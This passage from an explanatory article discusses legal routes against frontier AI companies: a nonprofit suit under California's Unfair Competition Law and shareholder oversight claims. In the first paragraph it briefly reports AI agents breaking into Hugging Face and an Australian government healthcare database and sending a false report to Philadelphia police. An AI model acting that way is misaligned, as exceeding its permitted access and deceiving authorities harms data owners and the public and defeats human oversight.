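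The groups are suing the companies, not their directors, so the business judgment rule is no defence. California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint applies the law to five practices, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve AI systems) and the development of superintelligence. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the complaint cites an agent that got into an Australian government healthcare database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

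Much of the complaint quotes the companies' own leaders. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Two days before the suit, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the insurance industry could cover. These statements make it hard for the companies to argue that the danger is imaginary. But if judges treat such warnings as admissions, executives may stop giving them, and the public would know less about what the companies fear.

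The groups first have to show that they lost money or property because of the practices. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it accepted that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. They then face the harder task of persuading a judge to draw the line between ordinary and forbidden AI research, which legislators have so far avoided doing. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

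Shareholders have also begun to use the duty of oversight in suits over AI. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a shareholder suit in a California federal court alleging that Alphabet's directors ignored signs that the company was unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. Because the alleged wrongdoing is a breach of existing law on copyright and biometric data, the claim fits the Caremark pattern better than a claim that a lawful model was too dangerous to release would.

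Delaware courts had not yet issued a final decision on a board's failure to oversee AI when lawyers at the firm Akerman reviewed the subject in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. The Boeing ruling suggests what a judge would look for if OpenAI's shareholders sued over the Hugging Face break-in. The shareholders would struggle to show that OpenAI had no oversight system at all, because it has a safety committee with real powers. They would probably focus on the emails in which two employees warned executives about monitoring, and on whether any director saw those emails before July.
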